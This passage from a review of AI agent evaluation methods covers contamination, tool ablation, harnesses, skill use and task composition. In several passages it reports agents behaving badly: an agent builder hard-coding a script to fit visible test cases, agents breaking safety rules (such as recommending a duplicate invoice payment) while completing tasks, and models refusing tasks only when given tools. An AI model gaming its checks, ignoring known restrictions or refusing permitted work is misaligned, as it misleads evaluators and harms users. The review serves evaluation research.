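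Comparing each set of issues with and without the disguise removes any constant difference in difficulty between the sets. Subtracting the change on the new issues then removes the effect of the disguise itself, which made the agent take about 1.3 more actions and use 22% more input tokens on those issues. By this estimate, lost familiarity accounts for the remaining 7.3 extra actions on the old issues and for the whole drop in success.

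The estimate assumes that, without any familiarity, the disguise would hurt the model's performance equally on both sets. This is doubtful because the model solved only 19 of the new issues, and those may have been the easiest, with causes so obvious that names hardly mattered.

The control is also too small to exclude a moderate effect. On the old issues, the disguise removed 24% of the model's successes. The same proportional loss on the new issues would have been four or five of the 19, and a few lucky results could hide that. The control is evidence that lost familiarity contributed to the drop, but not that it explains all 11.2 points. The other three models have no such control, so their drops may combine both causes.

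### Knowing the project or knowing the fix

Being familiar with a repository is different from recalling a fix. A model may know where Django keeps its database code without having seen a particular bug. That knowledge helps with new bugs in Django, and an employer might value it in a programmer. It helps less with a private project, while recalling a fix helps only with the bug it solved.

The control does not separate recall of fixes from familiarity with the project, because a new issue has an unknown fix and may also come from a less familiar project. A better test would use new bugs in famous old repositories, where the model's training data would include the project but not the fix. If the disguise lowered success equally on new and old bugs in these repositories, familiarity with the project would be the better explanation. If it lowered success only on the old bugs, recall of fixes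 would be the better explanation.

The existing evidence gives some support to the project-knowledge explanation. On the new issues, the disguise raised costs more in long-established, widely used repositories than in others. Chen and colleagues also disguised three repositories from SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about code, with no bugs to fix. GPT-5.4-mini's score on 144 questions fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek's score hardly changed, from 73.0 to 72.4, but the model needed 43% more actions.

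Answers to questions about code can also leak into training data. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found models repeating accepted answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow almost word for word, so even question answering does not separate knowledge of the project from recall of published answers.

On disguised code, the agents' success rates were between 75% and 92% of their normal rates. This is strong evidence that they don't mainly look up stored fixes by familiar names, but weaker evidence that they diagnose the bugs. A model might still recognise Django, as Gemini recognised some disguised planning puzzles, because the disguise leaves the names of outside libraries and the structure of most of the code unchanged. If an issue contains its own solution, the agent can still copy it. Repeating the recall test with disguised issues would show how much models can still remember.

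### When a fix in the training data does not help

Another approach leaves the tasks unchanged and sorts them by whether the model probably saw their fixes. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. It first finds words that recur in a repository but are rare elsewhere, and gives the model the text leading up to them. If the model's completions exactly match the original text more often than chance would explain, the repository was probably in its training data. The method then checks whether the fix was still in the repository's code at the model's training cutoff. On StarCoder2, an open model with public training data, it flagged 98% of the contaminated SWE-bench Verified tasks and 9% of the clean ones.

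Removing the flagged tasks lowered scores only slightly for recent models. The best entry Wu and colleagues examined had solved 394 of the 500 original tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 that remained (74.7%). The score for GPT-4, released in 2023, fell from 22.4% to 12.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better.

This comparison is less controlled than disguising the code, because the flagged and unflagged tasks contain different bugs. The apparent effect was larger on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, where the best entry's rate fell from 45% to 36%, but there are only 42 such tasks. The method can also miss a fix that later changes removed before the cutoff, even though the training data may include an older copy of the code with that fix.

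Wu and colleagues also examined 30 tasks that all of the top ten entries failed even though the fixes had probably been in the training data. In 16, the agents changed the wrong part of the code. In eight, they repaired only part of the bug, often because they missed some of the faulty code. One Django bug needed one new line in a function that returns the name of a time zone, but the agent instead rewrote a function in the code for one kind of database.

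Wu and colleagues describe such cases as memorised fixes that the model could not apply in the right place. The Django example does not clearly show this, because the agent wrote different code and may not have remembered the fix, even if it was in the training data. The failures do show that exposure to a fix is not enough to repair a bug, and that finding the right place remains a common obstacle.

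All ten entries solved the same 61 tasks whose fixes were not available from training. Of these, 49 needed changes to only one file, and in 21 the issue hinted at the solution. All ten failed another 25 tasks with unseen fixes, of which 15 needed changes to several files and none had such a hint. Without a remembered fix, the agents therefore succeeded mostly on single-file repairs, sometimes with help from the issue.

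### Fitting the visible examples

An agent can also learn a routine from examples it sees while working, rather than from training. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers or analysing databases. The builder received a written description of the job and two example cases. It could submit up to ten versions and got feedback on how each did on the examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases, which also tested parts of the description that the examples left out.

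Five builders each attempted ten such jobs. In 11 of the 50 attempts, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases. On the hidden cases, these 11 agents averaged only 9.9, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so agents with high visible scores were no better than average on the hidden cases.

One of the 11 came from the model Qwen3.6, which had to build an agent for analysing databases. It wrote a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. The script searched for phrases from the two examples, such as "recognized net sales", and ran prewritten database queries for those cases. The script scored 96 on the visible cases. On the hidden cases, five runs stopped after a hundredth of a second because the script did not recognise the request, and the sixth looked for a table that did not exist.

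Some failures have other causes. About 58% of the hidden-case runs that Wang and colleagues could trace failed basic checks, nearly always because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time. A badly built agent can crash on new input even if nobody fitted it to the examples. With only two visible cases, a builder may also have overlooked a requirement.

Another part of the benchmark gives a cleaner comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. Builders had to improve an existing agent. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues found code specialised for the visible cases in 14 of the 25 attempts. On a set of office and programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built an agent that used keywords to match each request to instructions for a known kind of task. The agent gained 59.4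 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

Part of this gap comes from chance. Each attempt kept the version with the best visible score, which favours versions that happened to do well on the visible cases. Both this luck and any specialised code make the final version score lower on hidden cases than on visible ones, so telling them apart requires inspecting the code.

More examples did not reliably prevent the problem. In a separate experiment with three builds per condition, the average hidden score for translating papers rose from 0 with no examples to 34.3 with two, but was 33.2 with four. For turning documents into slides, the average fell from 33.5 with two examples to 15.2 with four.

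## Tool use: the same task with and without tools

An agent that analyses scientific data has to know the subject and be able to write and run code. If it gets the answer wrong, the score does not show whether it lacked the knowledge or could not operate the tools. More training in the subject would help in the first case, and better tools in the second. Researchers try to separate the two explanations by setting the same problem with and without tools.

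### Two matched pairs in biology

*Same Biology, Different Scores*, a 2026 workshop paper, introduced DISSECT, a benchmark of nine biology tasks that include two matched pairs. Both tasks in a pair test the same scientific content, but only one requires the agent to run code. An agent that lacks the knowledge should fail both, while an agent that has the knowledge but can't run the code should fail only the task that requires code.

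Some frontier models scored near the maximum without code and near zero with it. Model rankings could also flip between the two versions, so "biology capability" may not be a single ability that one number can measure. Code tools sometimes made performance worse on tasks that mainly required reasoning.

Refusal was a third explanation for failure in the pairs. Some models refused a task when they had a tool interface but attempted it without the tools. A benchmark that counts refusals as wrong answers would record this as a lack of ability. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar problem with model providers, since one provider's content filter may block a prompt that another accepts. Testers can avoid this confusion by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

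The paper calls its evidence preliminary. Two pairs show that such collapses and reversals happen, but not how common they are. With so few tasks, an unusual file format or an unclear instruction in one of them could also cause much of a drop.

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) applied the same idea to laboratory instruments in a larger study. It compared nine agent configurations on 37 tasks, each done once in full and once as data analysis only. In the second version, every agent received the same clean data instead of the data it had collected itself, so an improvement could come from better data as well as from not having to operate the instruments.

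### Equal scores, opposite strengths

Suppose that a coding task in biology requires an agent to know the science and run the code correctly, and that these two abilities are independent. Agent A knows the science 90% of the time and runs the code correctly 50% of the time. The figures are reversed for agent B.

| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 45% |
| Agent B | 50% | 45% |

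A benchmark that always requires code would give the two agents the same score. The version without code shows that A would gain most from better tools and B from more knowledge. If A ran the code correctly only 40% of the time, its score with code would fall to 36%. B would then score higher than A with code but lower without it, and the rankings would flip as they did in DISSECT.

Dividing an agent's score with code by its score without code gives its skill with the tools, which is 50% for A and 90% for B. This works only if using code makes the task harder and never easier. If the agent can also use code to avoid arithmetic mistakes, the ratio combines the two effects and doesn't measure either one separately. A third version of the task, which supplies the scientific method and asks only for the code, would test tool skill more directly.

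### What a tool does and what it shows

Removing a tool can also remove information. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. The agent could see business terms but not the names of the tables and columns that held the data. A translator tool turned requests in business terms into queries, which were the only place the agent could see those names.

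Khoeurn and colleagues compared the agent with the translator, without it, and with a read-only lookup in its place. The lookup gave the table and column behind each term but wrote no queries. The effect of having the translator then splits into two parts:

translator − nothing = (translator − lookup) + (lookup − nothing)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on one type of database, the result in percentage points was

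6.6 = −18.3 + 24.9.

Seeing the names raised success by 24.9 points, while using the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3. These effects partly cancel, so a tester who only removed the translator would have found a small effect that was not statistically significant. The lookup did better than the translator in all eight settings, significantly so in six, perhaps partly because this translator could not express every query. The result therefore does not mean that translators in general are harmful.

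The researchers also replaced the names of tables and columns with meaningless codes. Without the translator, Gemini's success rate fell from 76.8% with the original names to 22.2% with the codes, apparently because it had been guessing the names from the business terms. How much an agent depends on a tool can therefore vary with how much it can guess.

Comparing results with and without a tool is also uninformative if the agent never uses the tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting how often the agent used the tool on each task, because an agent may not call a tool that is available to it.

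### The same model in different harnesses

The harness can affect scores as well, since it determines which tools a model has and how it must call them. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on the same 274 office and programming tasks. A program checked the finished work and gave partial credit for each completed part, up to 100 points per task. These are the average scores of four of the models in their worst and best harnesses:

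| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 6.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39.2 |

The harness can also change which model scores higher. Qwen beat Gemma by about six points in OpenCode but trailed it by 27 in Goose.

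The trajectories help explain Qwen's large gap. In 261 runs with Goose, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not have, nearly all of them attempts to open a file with a "read" command. OpenCode has such a command, but in Goose, models have to read text files through the command line, as other models did. Qwen could read files and do most of the work in one harness, but did not adapt to the other. In some tasks, it eventually found the information it needed but never produced the finished files. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small gaps may be due to chance, but a gap of 39 points over 274 tasks is too large to be chance.

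How much the harness matters relative to the model depends on which models are compared. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in the same five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. The typical gap between the best and worst model in one harness was 47.9 percentage points, while the typical gap between harnesses for one model was 8.3. Among the five highest-scoring models, the corresponding gaps were 7.9 and 9.6 points. Keeping only the top scorers necessarily narrows the gap between models, but a buyer choosing among those five would have as much reason to compare harnesses as models.

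The harness can affect which tasks an agent solves even when the score stays the same. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, GPT-5.5 had the same pass rate in two harnesses but solved different tasks.

By contrast, *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* found surprisingly little difference between agents that alternated written reasoning with actions and agents that used a standard format for tool calls. The fit between the available tools and the task mattered much more. This is compatible with Qwen's result, because the model's trouble in Goose came largely from acting as if it had a tool that was not there.

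### Recognising, following and holding back

Other tests inspect the agent's steps as well as its results. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use written skill files correctly. It paired 79 real skills with 177 tasks that offered tempting shortcuts the skills forbid. As usual with such files, the agent had to decide from a skill's name and description whether to open it.

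To credit only behaviour that came from the skill, the researchers hid each skill file from a strong model and dropped any requirement the model would have met anyway. A remaining requirement might be, for example, a limit on requests per user, where a programmer would more commonly set one per internet address.

Each run received three scores:

- **Trigger** is 1 if the agent opened the right skill and 0 if it did not.
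- **Compliance** is the weighted share of the prescribed steps that it followed.
- **Boundary** is the weighted share of the prohibitions that it respected.

The combined score is

trigger × (0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × boundary).

The best of eight models, GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, averaged only 0.613. The separate scores show different weaknesses in different models. In this table, the last two columns include only runs in which the agent opened the skill:

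| Model and harness | Opened the skill | Followed steps | Respected prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 97.2% | 62.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 96.6% | 49.0% | 70.9% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 32.4% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| GLM-5.1, Codex | 70.6% | 59.9% | 61.6% |

In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 opened the right skill in only a third of its runs, but once it had opened a skill, it followed the steps about as well as GPT-5.5. The runs in which it opened the right skill might have had easier tasks, so the comparison alone does not prove that its main problem was recognising which skill to use.

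Han and colleagues provide better evidence from a paired experiment in Codex. They ran each task once in the usual way and once with the full skill text already in the agent's instructions. Models used the skill more often when they had the text from the start, especially models that had often missed it in the usual runs. On tasks where a model used the skill both times, its scores were about the same. This suggests that the models had more trouble recognising that a skill applied than following it after a delay.

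Adding unrelated skills also made recognition harder. When Han and colleagues increased the number of installed skills from 1 to 10, weaker models more often opened none. They rarely opened the wrong one. Increasing the number to 30 made little further difference.

Agents should also avoid using a skill when it does not apply. On 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but did not need its procedure, the models that were best at using skills tended to be worse at avoiding unnecessary use. The six models differed on only nine of these tasks, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for most of the unnecessary uses, so this is weak evidence of a general trade-off.

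Following a skill only partway could be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the skill with runs of the same model on the same task without skills. Agents with a combined score below about 0.5 tended to complete less of the task than they did without skills, while those above it tended to complete more. The lower-scoring agents sometimes committed to the skill's tools or format without finishing the procedure.

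Another language model judged whether runs met the requirements that a program could not check. When it rescored 83 runs three times, scores for individual runs varied noticeably, but the ranking of models barely changed. The average scores are therefore more reliable than the score for any single run.

### When behaviour changes but the score does not

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, compared trajectories directly. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 programming tasks, once with a skill file and once without, and analysed each pair of runs in four steps:

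1. Label every action as reading, writing, running, searching or thinking.
2. Divide both runs into phases, such as looking around, writing code and debugging, and match up the phases.
3. Record where the matched parts differ, including files that only the agent with the skill wrote.
4. Use fixed rules to check each difference for five patterns, such as copying from the skill file or adding work that nobody requested.

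The skills raised the average share of passed tests by only 0.3 percentage points. Results improved on three tasks, got worse on one, and stayed the same on 45. Yet Zhou and colleagues found 696 differences in behaviour and 522 instances of the five patterns. The two most common patterns each occurred about four times per task. In one, the agent added checks for easily missed cases, and in the other it copied text from the skill file that counted as unsuitable for the project under the rules.

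Test scores had little room to improve, because Claude already passed at least 90% of the tests on 37 of the 49 tasks without a skill. Token use could still change, and on one task the skill increased it 22-fold while raising the pass rate from 64% to 79%.

The 522 patterns are not all effects of the skills. Two runs of the same agent can differ by chance, and Zhou and colleagues had only one run per condition. Comparing two runs without the skill would show how many patterns appear by chance. Copying is the most convincing of the five, because the copied text appears in the skill file but not in the run without the skill. But the researchers did not check their automatic labels against human judgements, and some copies that the rules classed as harmful were correct.

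The rules also missed the cause of the only drop in test scores, from 100% to 80%, because none of the five patterns covered stopping too early. In that task, the skill ended with an instruction to save and document the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, it had gone on to check its code.

### Correct work that breaks a safety rule

An agent may also have to complete a task within limits on how it does so, and its success rate can then have several explanations. ShellBench tests this by giving each task separate requirements for correctness and safety. According to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026), the November edition covered 53,100 runs by 12 models. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness requirement, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety requirement. In the December edition, which covered 19 models, the figure was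 4,560 of 40,871 (11.2%).

In one task, agents had to reconcile freight invoices. In November, 214 of 531 submissions failed a safety requirement about payments, for example by recommending that the user pay the same invoice twice. Another task required a day's plan to include a child's school pickup, so leaving it out counted as a safety failure. The figures therefore count violations of very different requirements, not actual harm.

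ShellBench mostly grades the finished work, so it does not show whether an agent that broke a rule missed the relevant record or read it and failed to act on it. *BARC-Bench* (2026) addresses this with 110 harmless workplace requests that agents could carry out in harmful ways. The safest model, GPT-6 Astra, broke a restriction at least once in five attempts on 27.3% of the tasks. In many failures, the agents had found the restriction but did not apply it, so better search would not fix those cases.

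Grading errors make ShellBench's exact rate uncertain. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and Koc and colleagues had people review a sample of its decisions. The reviewers confirmed 81 of 84 passes on safety requirements but only 10 of 17 failures. Wrongly recorded failures would raise the rate and missed failures would lower it, but the sample is too small to show which effect is larger.

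### When the right steps are a routine

Like other behavioural evidence, a trajectory can refute a claim more easily than confirm one. If an agent never opened a skill file, it did not follow the file in that run, but opening the file does not show that the agent benefited from it.

Even an agent that uses a skill successfully may be following a routine. In one task, Zhou and colleagues found that a skill file on writing safe command-line scripts raised the share of passed tests from 73% to 91%. The agent achieved this by copying the file's template almost word for word, which they describe as "retrieval rather than synthesis". A tester who checked only that the agent opened the right file, wrote a script and passed more tests would have missed the copying.

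High compliance in Han and colleagues' test has the same limitation. The skill file already lists the steps and often their order, so an agent can follow it without being able to rearrange them. Checking the steps too strictly could reward agents that rely on routines, because an agent that found another valid method would lose marks. Han and colleagues reduce this risk by accepting any variant that the skill allows.

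A tester could check for copying with a matched pair of tasks, keeping the skill file the same but changing the second task so that one part of the file's template no longer fits. For instance, the new task might require a script to continue after an error when the template makes it stop. An agent that copies would reproduce the template and fail, while one that understands what each part does would change only the part that doesn't fit. The tester would also need to run the agent without the file, since the agent might already know how to write the new script.

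## Recombination: web tasks joined together

The most direct test of skill composition is to give an agent a new task made by joining tasks it can already do, like the eight untried pairs in the earlier example of fetching and reporting skills. Researchers have run this test on web agents, which read a page and then click, type and select to finish a job. Success usually falls sharply on the joined tasks. Some of this drop is inevitable because more can go wrong in a longer task, so researchers have to compare the drop with what the added length alone would cause.

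### Fifty joined tasks

MiniWoB is a set of about 100 miniature web pages, each with one job, such as ticking checkboxes or entering a password. Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues joined two to eight of these jobs at a time to make CompWoB, a set of 50 new tasks (*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, 2023). Thirty have two parts and ten have three. In one task, the agent must select checkboxes, enter a password and then close a dialog, much like logging in to an online bank. The agent passes only if it completes every part.

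The researchers tested two kinds of agent. Prompted agents used GPT-3.5 with a few worked examples of single tasks in their instructions. Fine-tuned agents used much smaller models trained on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations of single tasks. Neither kind was given a demonstration of a joined task.

| Agents | Single tasks | Joined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, average | 94.0% | 24.9% |
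| Fine-tuned, average | 85.4% | 54.8% |
| HTML-T5++, the best fine-tuned agent | 95.2% | 61.5% |

Stronger models, including GPT-4, raised the prompted average to 42.3%, and the best of them reached 56.0%.

In another version, the instructions mentioned the parts out of the order in which the agent had to do them, as in "click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button". The average fell further, from 24.9% to 18.0% for the prompted agents and from 54.8% to 31.0% for the fine-tuned ones.

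The prompted agents had a disadvantage on the joined tasks. One of them, Synapse, passed 98.5% of single tasks with examples designed for each task, but on a joined task it received examples for only one of the parts. Missing examples do not explain the whole drop, since another agent, RCI, received examples for the first two parts and still fell from 90.6% to 28.7%.

### How large a drop to expect

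If an agent passes each part with probability p, and the parts succeed or fail independently, it passes a task with n parts with probability pⁿ. At 94% per part, this gives about 88% for two parts, 78% for four and 61% for eight. The prompted agents passed 24.9%, far below the eight-part figure, although most CompWoB tasks have only two or three parts. For HTML-T5++, at 95.2% per part, the same formula gives 91% for two-part tasks and 67% for eight-part tasks, but it passed only 61.5% overall.

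Furuta and colleagues calculated a similar baseline for each joined task by multiplying the success rates of its parts. This baseline correlated with the agents' actual success (0.69), so harder parts explain some of the differences between tasks. Success was also lower on tasks with longer instructions and more deeply nested page code.

The parts need not be independent. If the same fault causes several parts to fail in the same runs, the agent will pass the whole task at a rate higher than pⁿ. For example, if the harness crashes in 6% of runs and the agent is otherwise perfect, it will pass the whole task in 94% of runs, however many parts the task has.

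If the agent passes less often than pⁿ, at least one part must be harder in the joined task than alone, even when the earlier parts have gone well. An early mistake that ruins everything after it cannot explain the shortfall, because pⁿ already counts that task as failed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that long tasks fail faster than a constant error rate predicts because agents rarely notice and undo early errors. That explanation holds only if unnoticed errors also make later ones more likely, since a constant error rate with no recovery would give a success rate of pⁿ.

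### From three parts to eight

CompWoB has few tasks with more than five parts, so Li, Liu and colleagues (*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, 2026) wrote a program that can join any combination drawn from ten of the original jobs. Their benchmark, CompWoB+, has 100 tasks for each number of parts from three to eight, with all the parts of a task on one page.

Qwen3-8B passed 85% of the three-part tasks. If all parts are equally hard, that is 94.7% per part, which predicts a pass rate of about 65% (0.947⁸) on the eight-part tasks.

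| Model | Three parts | Eight parts, predicted | Eight parts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 65% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 92% | 46% |

Qwen would have to pass each part only 81% of the time to end up at 19%. Something about the larger tasks made the parts harder. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a failure to generalise to new combinations.

Other web tasks show no such extra drop in success. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built MiniWeb, a set of 65 artificial websites with 369 tasks, and labelled each task with the basic interactions it needs, such as searching or setting a filter. Ten small open models passed an average of 62% of the tasks with one interaction. On tasks with n interactions, their average success was within 3.8 percentage points of 0.62ⁿ for every n tested.

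This match may hide a small drop in performance from combining interactions, because the models differed in ability. Suppose two agents pass single interactions 50% and 74% of the time, an average of 62%. Cubing that average gives 23.8%, but if the interactions are independent, the agents would pass an average of 26.5% of three-interaction tasks. Even so, MiniWeb shows no collapse like the one in CompWoB+.

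Two differences between the benchmarks could explain this. In CompWoB+, the model has to navigate a page crowded with unrelated forms and buttons. It also has to write all its actions in a single answer, while an agent in MiniWeb sees the result of each action before choosing the next.

### Splitting the page and the goal

Li and colleagues also tested a method that makes crowded pages simpler, called Test-Time Environment Decomposition (TTED). On CompWoB+ it has four steps:

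1. The model splits the instruction into its parts.
2. For each part, it copies the relevant code into a small page of its own.
3. It writes actions for each small page and tries them in a simulated browser. It then judges the result and makes up to three attempts.
4. It receives its successful attempts as examples and writes the actions for the original page.

On eight-part tasks, TTED raised Qwen3-8B's success from 19% to 61% and GPT-4o-mini's from 46% to 88%, close to the 65% and 92% expected if the parts succeeded or failed independently. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 78%. Since TTED did not retrain the models, they must already have had most of the necessary skills. The models also wrote the final sequence of actions themselves, which is evidence that they have at least some ability to combine skills.

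The crowded page may have caused the original failures, but TTED does more than remove clutter. The prompt for the first step names the parts, the simulated browser exposes mistakes, and the model can try again. The small pages also keep the original names of buttons and fields, so in the last step the model can copy commands that have already worked. Any of these could account for much of the gain.

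A second experiment separates two of the changes. Li and colleagues used TTED to train Qwen3-8B on WebArena, a set of realistic websites, with the model's own judgements as feedback. They then removed parts of the method:

| What the model did at each step | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12.5% |
| Reduced the page to what was relevant | 12.4% |
| Chose a specific next goal | 15.0% |
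| Both | 21.0% |

Reducing the page helped only when the model also had a specific next goal, and choosing a goal without reducing the page gave a gain small enough to be due to chance. Clutter alone therefore does not explain the failures on these sites.

One example shows how the two changes can work together. The task was to count the commits (saved changes) a programmer named Eric had made to a project on a certain day. Without TTED, the model mistook a link labelled "2,320 Commits" for plain text and reported that the question could not be answered from the page. With TTED, it set a goal of opening that link and did so.

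Other agents also benefit when the work is divided for them. In *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025), every phone agent tested did notably better when researchers had split the joined tasks by hand.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues provide a clearer case, because they improved the individual skills first. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 3,100 recordings, mostly of single interactions. On websites it had not seen, its success rate rose from 55.3% to 80.3% on single interactions, but only from 38.7% to 39.2% on full tasks. It often stopped before reaching the later steps.

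They then added an untrained copy of the model as a planner, which gave the trained copy one short instruction at a time. Success on full tasks rose to 58.1%, compared with 45.2% when both copies were untrained. The trained model could not combine its skills by itself, but it could with a planner. A claim about composition should therefore specify whether it concerns the model or the whole agent.

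### Checking the parts first

Failure on a joined task is evidence against composition only if the agent can do the parts. Suppose an agent always fails one of the ten jobs in CompWoB+ and always passes the other nine. If no job repeats within a task, the agent would pass 70% of random three-part tasks and 20% of eight-part ones, because the rest include the job it fails. If parts were equally hard and failed independently, the 70% pass rate on three-part tasks would predict 39% on eight-part ones. The agent would fall well short of that, so a single missing skill would look like an inability to combine skills.

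This is unlikely to explain all of Qwen's drop. An agent that fails one particular job half the time would match Qwen's 85% on three-part tasks but still pass 60% of eight-part tasks. However, CompWoB+ has only ten combinations of each size, each with ten variations, so the hard jobs may not be evenly spread. Testing each job alone would settle the question, but the benchmark has no tasks with fewer than three parts.

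Uneven skills are common. None of the ten models tested on MiniWeb succeeded at more than 24% of dragging interactions, such as moving a slider. MiniWeb also checks each interaction separately, so it can detect a missed step even when the result looks plausible. In one task, an agent had to search a map for coffee, set the minimum rating to four stars and open a certain café. It opened the right café without setting the rating.

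Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, developed a stricter check for questions that combine several facts, such as whether the telephone or powered flight came first. Before they count a wrong answer as a failure of composition, the model has to pass two gates:

1. **Stable facts.** The model gives each date correctly and consistently when the researchers reword the question.
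2. **Correct sub-questions.** The model answers each part correctly on its own, in the form in which the full question uses it.

Three models were almost equally stable on single facts, at between 87.7% and 89.9%. On two-fact questions that had passed the gates, Qwen3-8B failed none, Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%. Each figure comes from at most 25 questions, but missing knowledge can't easily explain the gap between the models. Without the first gate, the measured failure rates would have been 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, because some questions would have included facts the models did not reliably know.

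The gates do not rule out some other explanations for failure. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures and found that 28% were problems of format or scoring. When they let Qwen3-8B reason at length before answering, it corrected 23 of the 32 failures they retested. Many of these failures therefore came from too little reasoning before answering, not from a lasting inability to combine facts.

The same check could work for web agents, although it was used on models answering questions from memory. For the first gate, a tester would run each part alone several times, with different wording and page layouts. For the second, the tester would show the full eight-part page but ask for only one part. An agent that failed the second gate would have trouble with the crowded page. An agent that passed both but did worse than pⁿ on the whole task would have trouble joining the parts.

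### How new the combination must be

Success on a joined task can also be misleading if a routine for familiar tasks happens to work on the new one. Most CompWoB instructions connect the parts with "and then", so an agent can do the parts in the order they are mentioned. In the task with checkboxes, a password and a dialog, no part needs another's output. Success there shows that the agent can carry out several familiar tasks in sequence, but not that it can pass information from one to another.

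The reversed instructions keep the parts the same, but an agent can no longer succeed by doing them in the order they are mentioned. The fine-tuned agents lost 43% of their successes and the prompted agents 28%, so the fine-tuned agents' advantage on ordinary joined tasks depended partly on a familiar order. A task can also test whether an agent passes information between steps by making each step depend on the last. In the joined tasks that *CompoWorld* (2026) generates for training, one service, such as a database, supplies information that the agent needs for the next, such as email.

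A test can also use new combinations that are no longer than those in training. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that combine two or four facts. Its failure rate fell from 69.8% to 24.5% on four-fact questions that passed the gates, but only from 81.1% to 74.2% on eight-fact questions. Testing only four-fact questions would have suggested a general ability to combine facts, but the eight-fact results show that most of the improvement was limited to shorter questions.

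He et al. prove that success on combined tasks depends on the model's error rate on single tasks and on how closely the situations it meets during a combined task match those in its single-task training. A situation is, roughly, the skill to use next and its input. For example, deleting 2 from a particular binary search tree is the same situation whether the tree was given at the start or built in earlier steps. A task can therefore be new as a whole even if every step in it is familiar.

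Such tasks are the fairest test of composition. The proof assumes that any situation in a correct run could also have occurred in single-task training. A page with eight forms may break this assumption if the agent has practised only on pages with one, so failure there might come from unfamiliar input. A good test uses steps the agent could have met in single-task training, arranged so that no routine for a similar task gives the right result.

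### Newer models

The models tested in CompWoB are old, and those in CompWoB+ are small or old, so their results may not apply to stronger current models. Qwen3-8B solved 12.1% of the WebArena tasks without TTED, while GPT-5.5 has scored 67.3% on a version of that benchmark with different checks.

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing documents. It joined OSWorld's tasks into chains of two to four, 347 in all, and ran every chain in two ways. The agent received either all the tasks at once or one task at a time with its earlier work still in place. The total number of steps allowed was the same both ways.

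| Model | Chains completed, all at once | Chains completed, one at a time | Tasks completed, all at once | Tasks completed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

The low completion rates do not by themselves show that the models cannot combine tasks. If GPT-5.5 had a 63% chance of completing each task, independent of the others, it would complete about 27% of the chains, averaged over the three lengths. It completed 31%. When it was given all the tasks at once, the predicted rate was about 14% and it completed 15%. Any extra difficulty from joining tasks must therefore already be included in the rates for individual tasks. To measure that difficulty, Siu and colleagues would need the models' success rates on the same tasks outside the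 chains. They give only GPT-5.5's published score on the whole of OSWorld, and just over half of OSWorld's tasks appear in the chains.

Three of the four models completed significantly more chains when they received one task at a time, which again suggests that dividing the work helps. The scoring may account for some of this gain, because a program checked each result immediately, before later work could spoil it. When the models received all the tasks at once, the program checked everything at the end.

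The failures also had different causes. Siu and colleagues had a language model classify 320 failed runs, and 60% were near misses, such as a file with one wrong value. An agent could make that kind of mistake on a single task. But in 15% of the failures where tasks were given one at a time, the agent took at most one action on a later task before declaring it done. This looks more like a problem with continuing from one task to the next.

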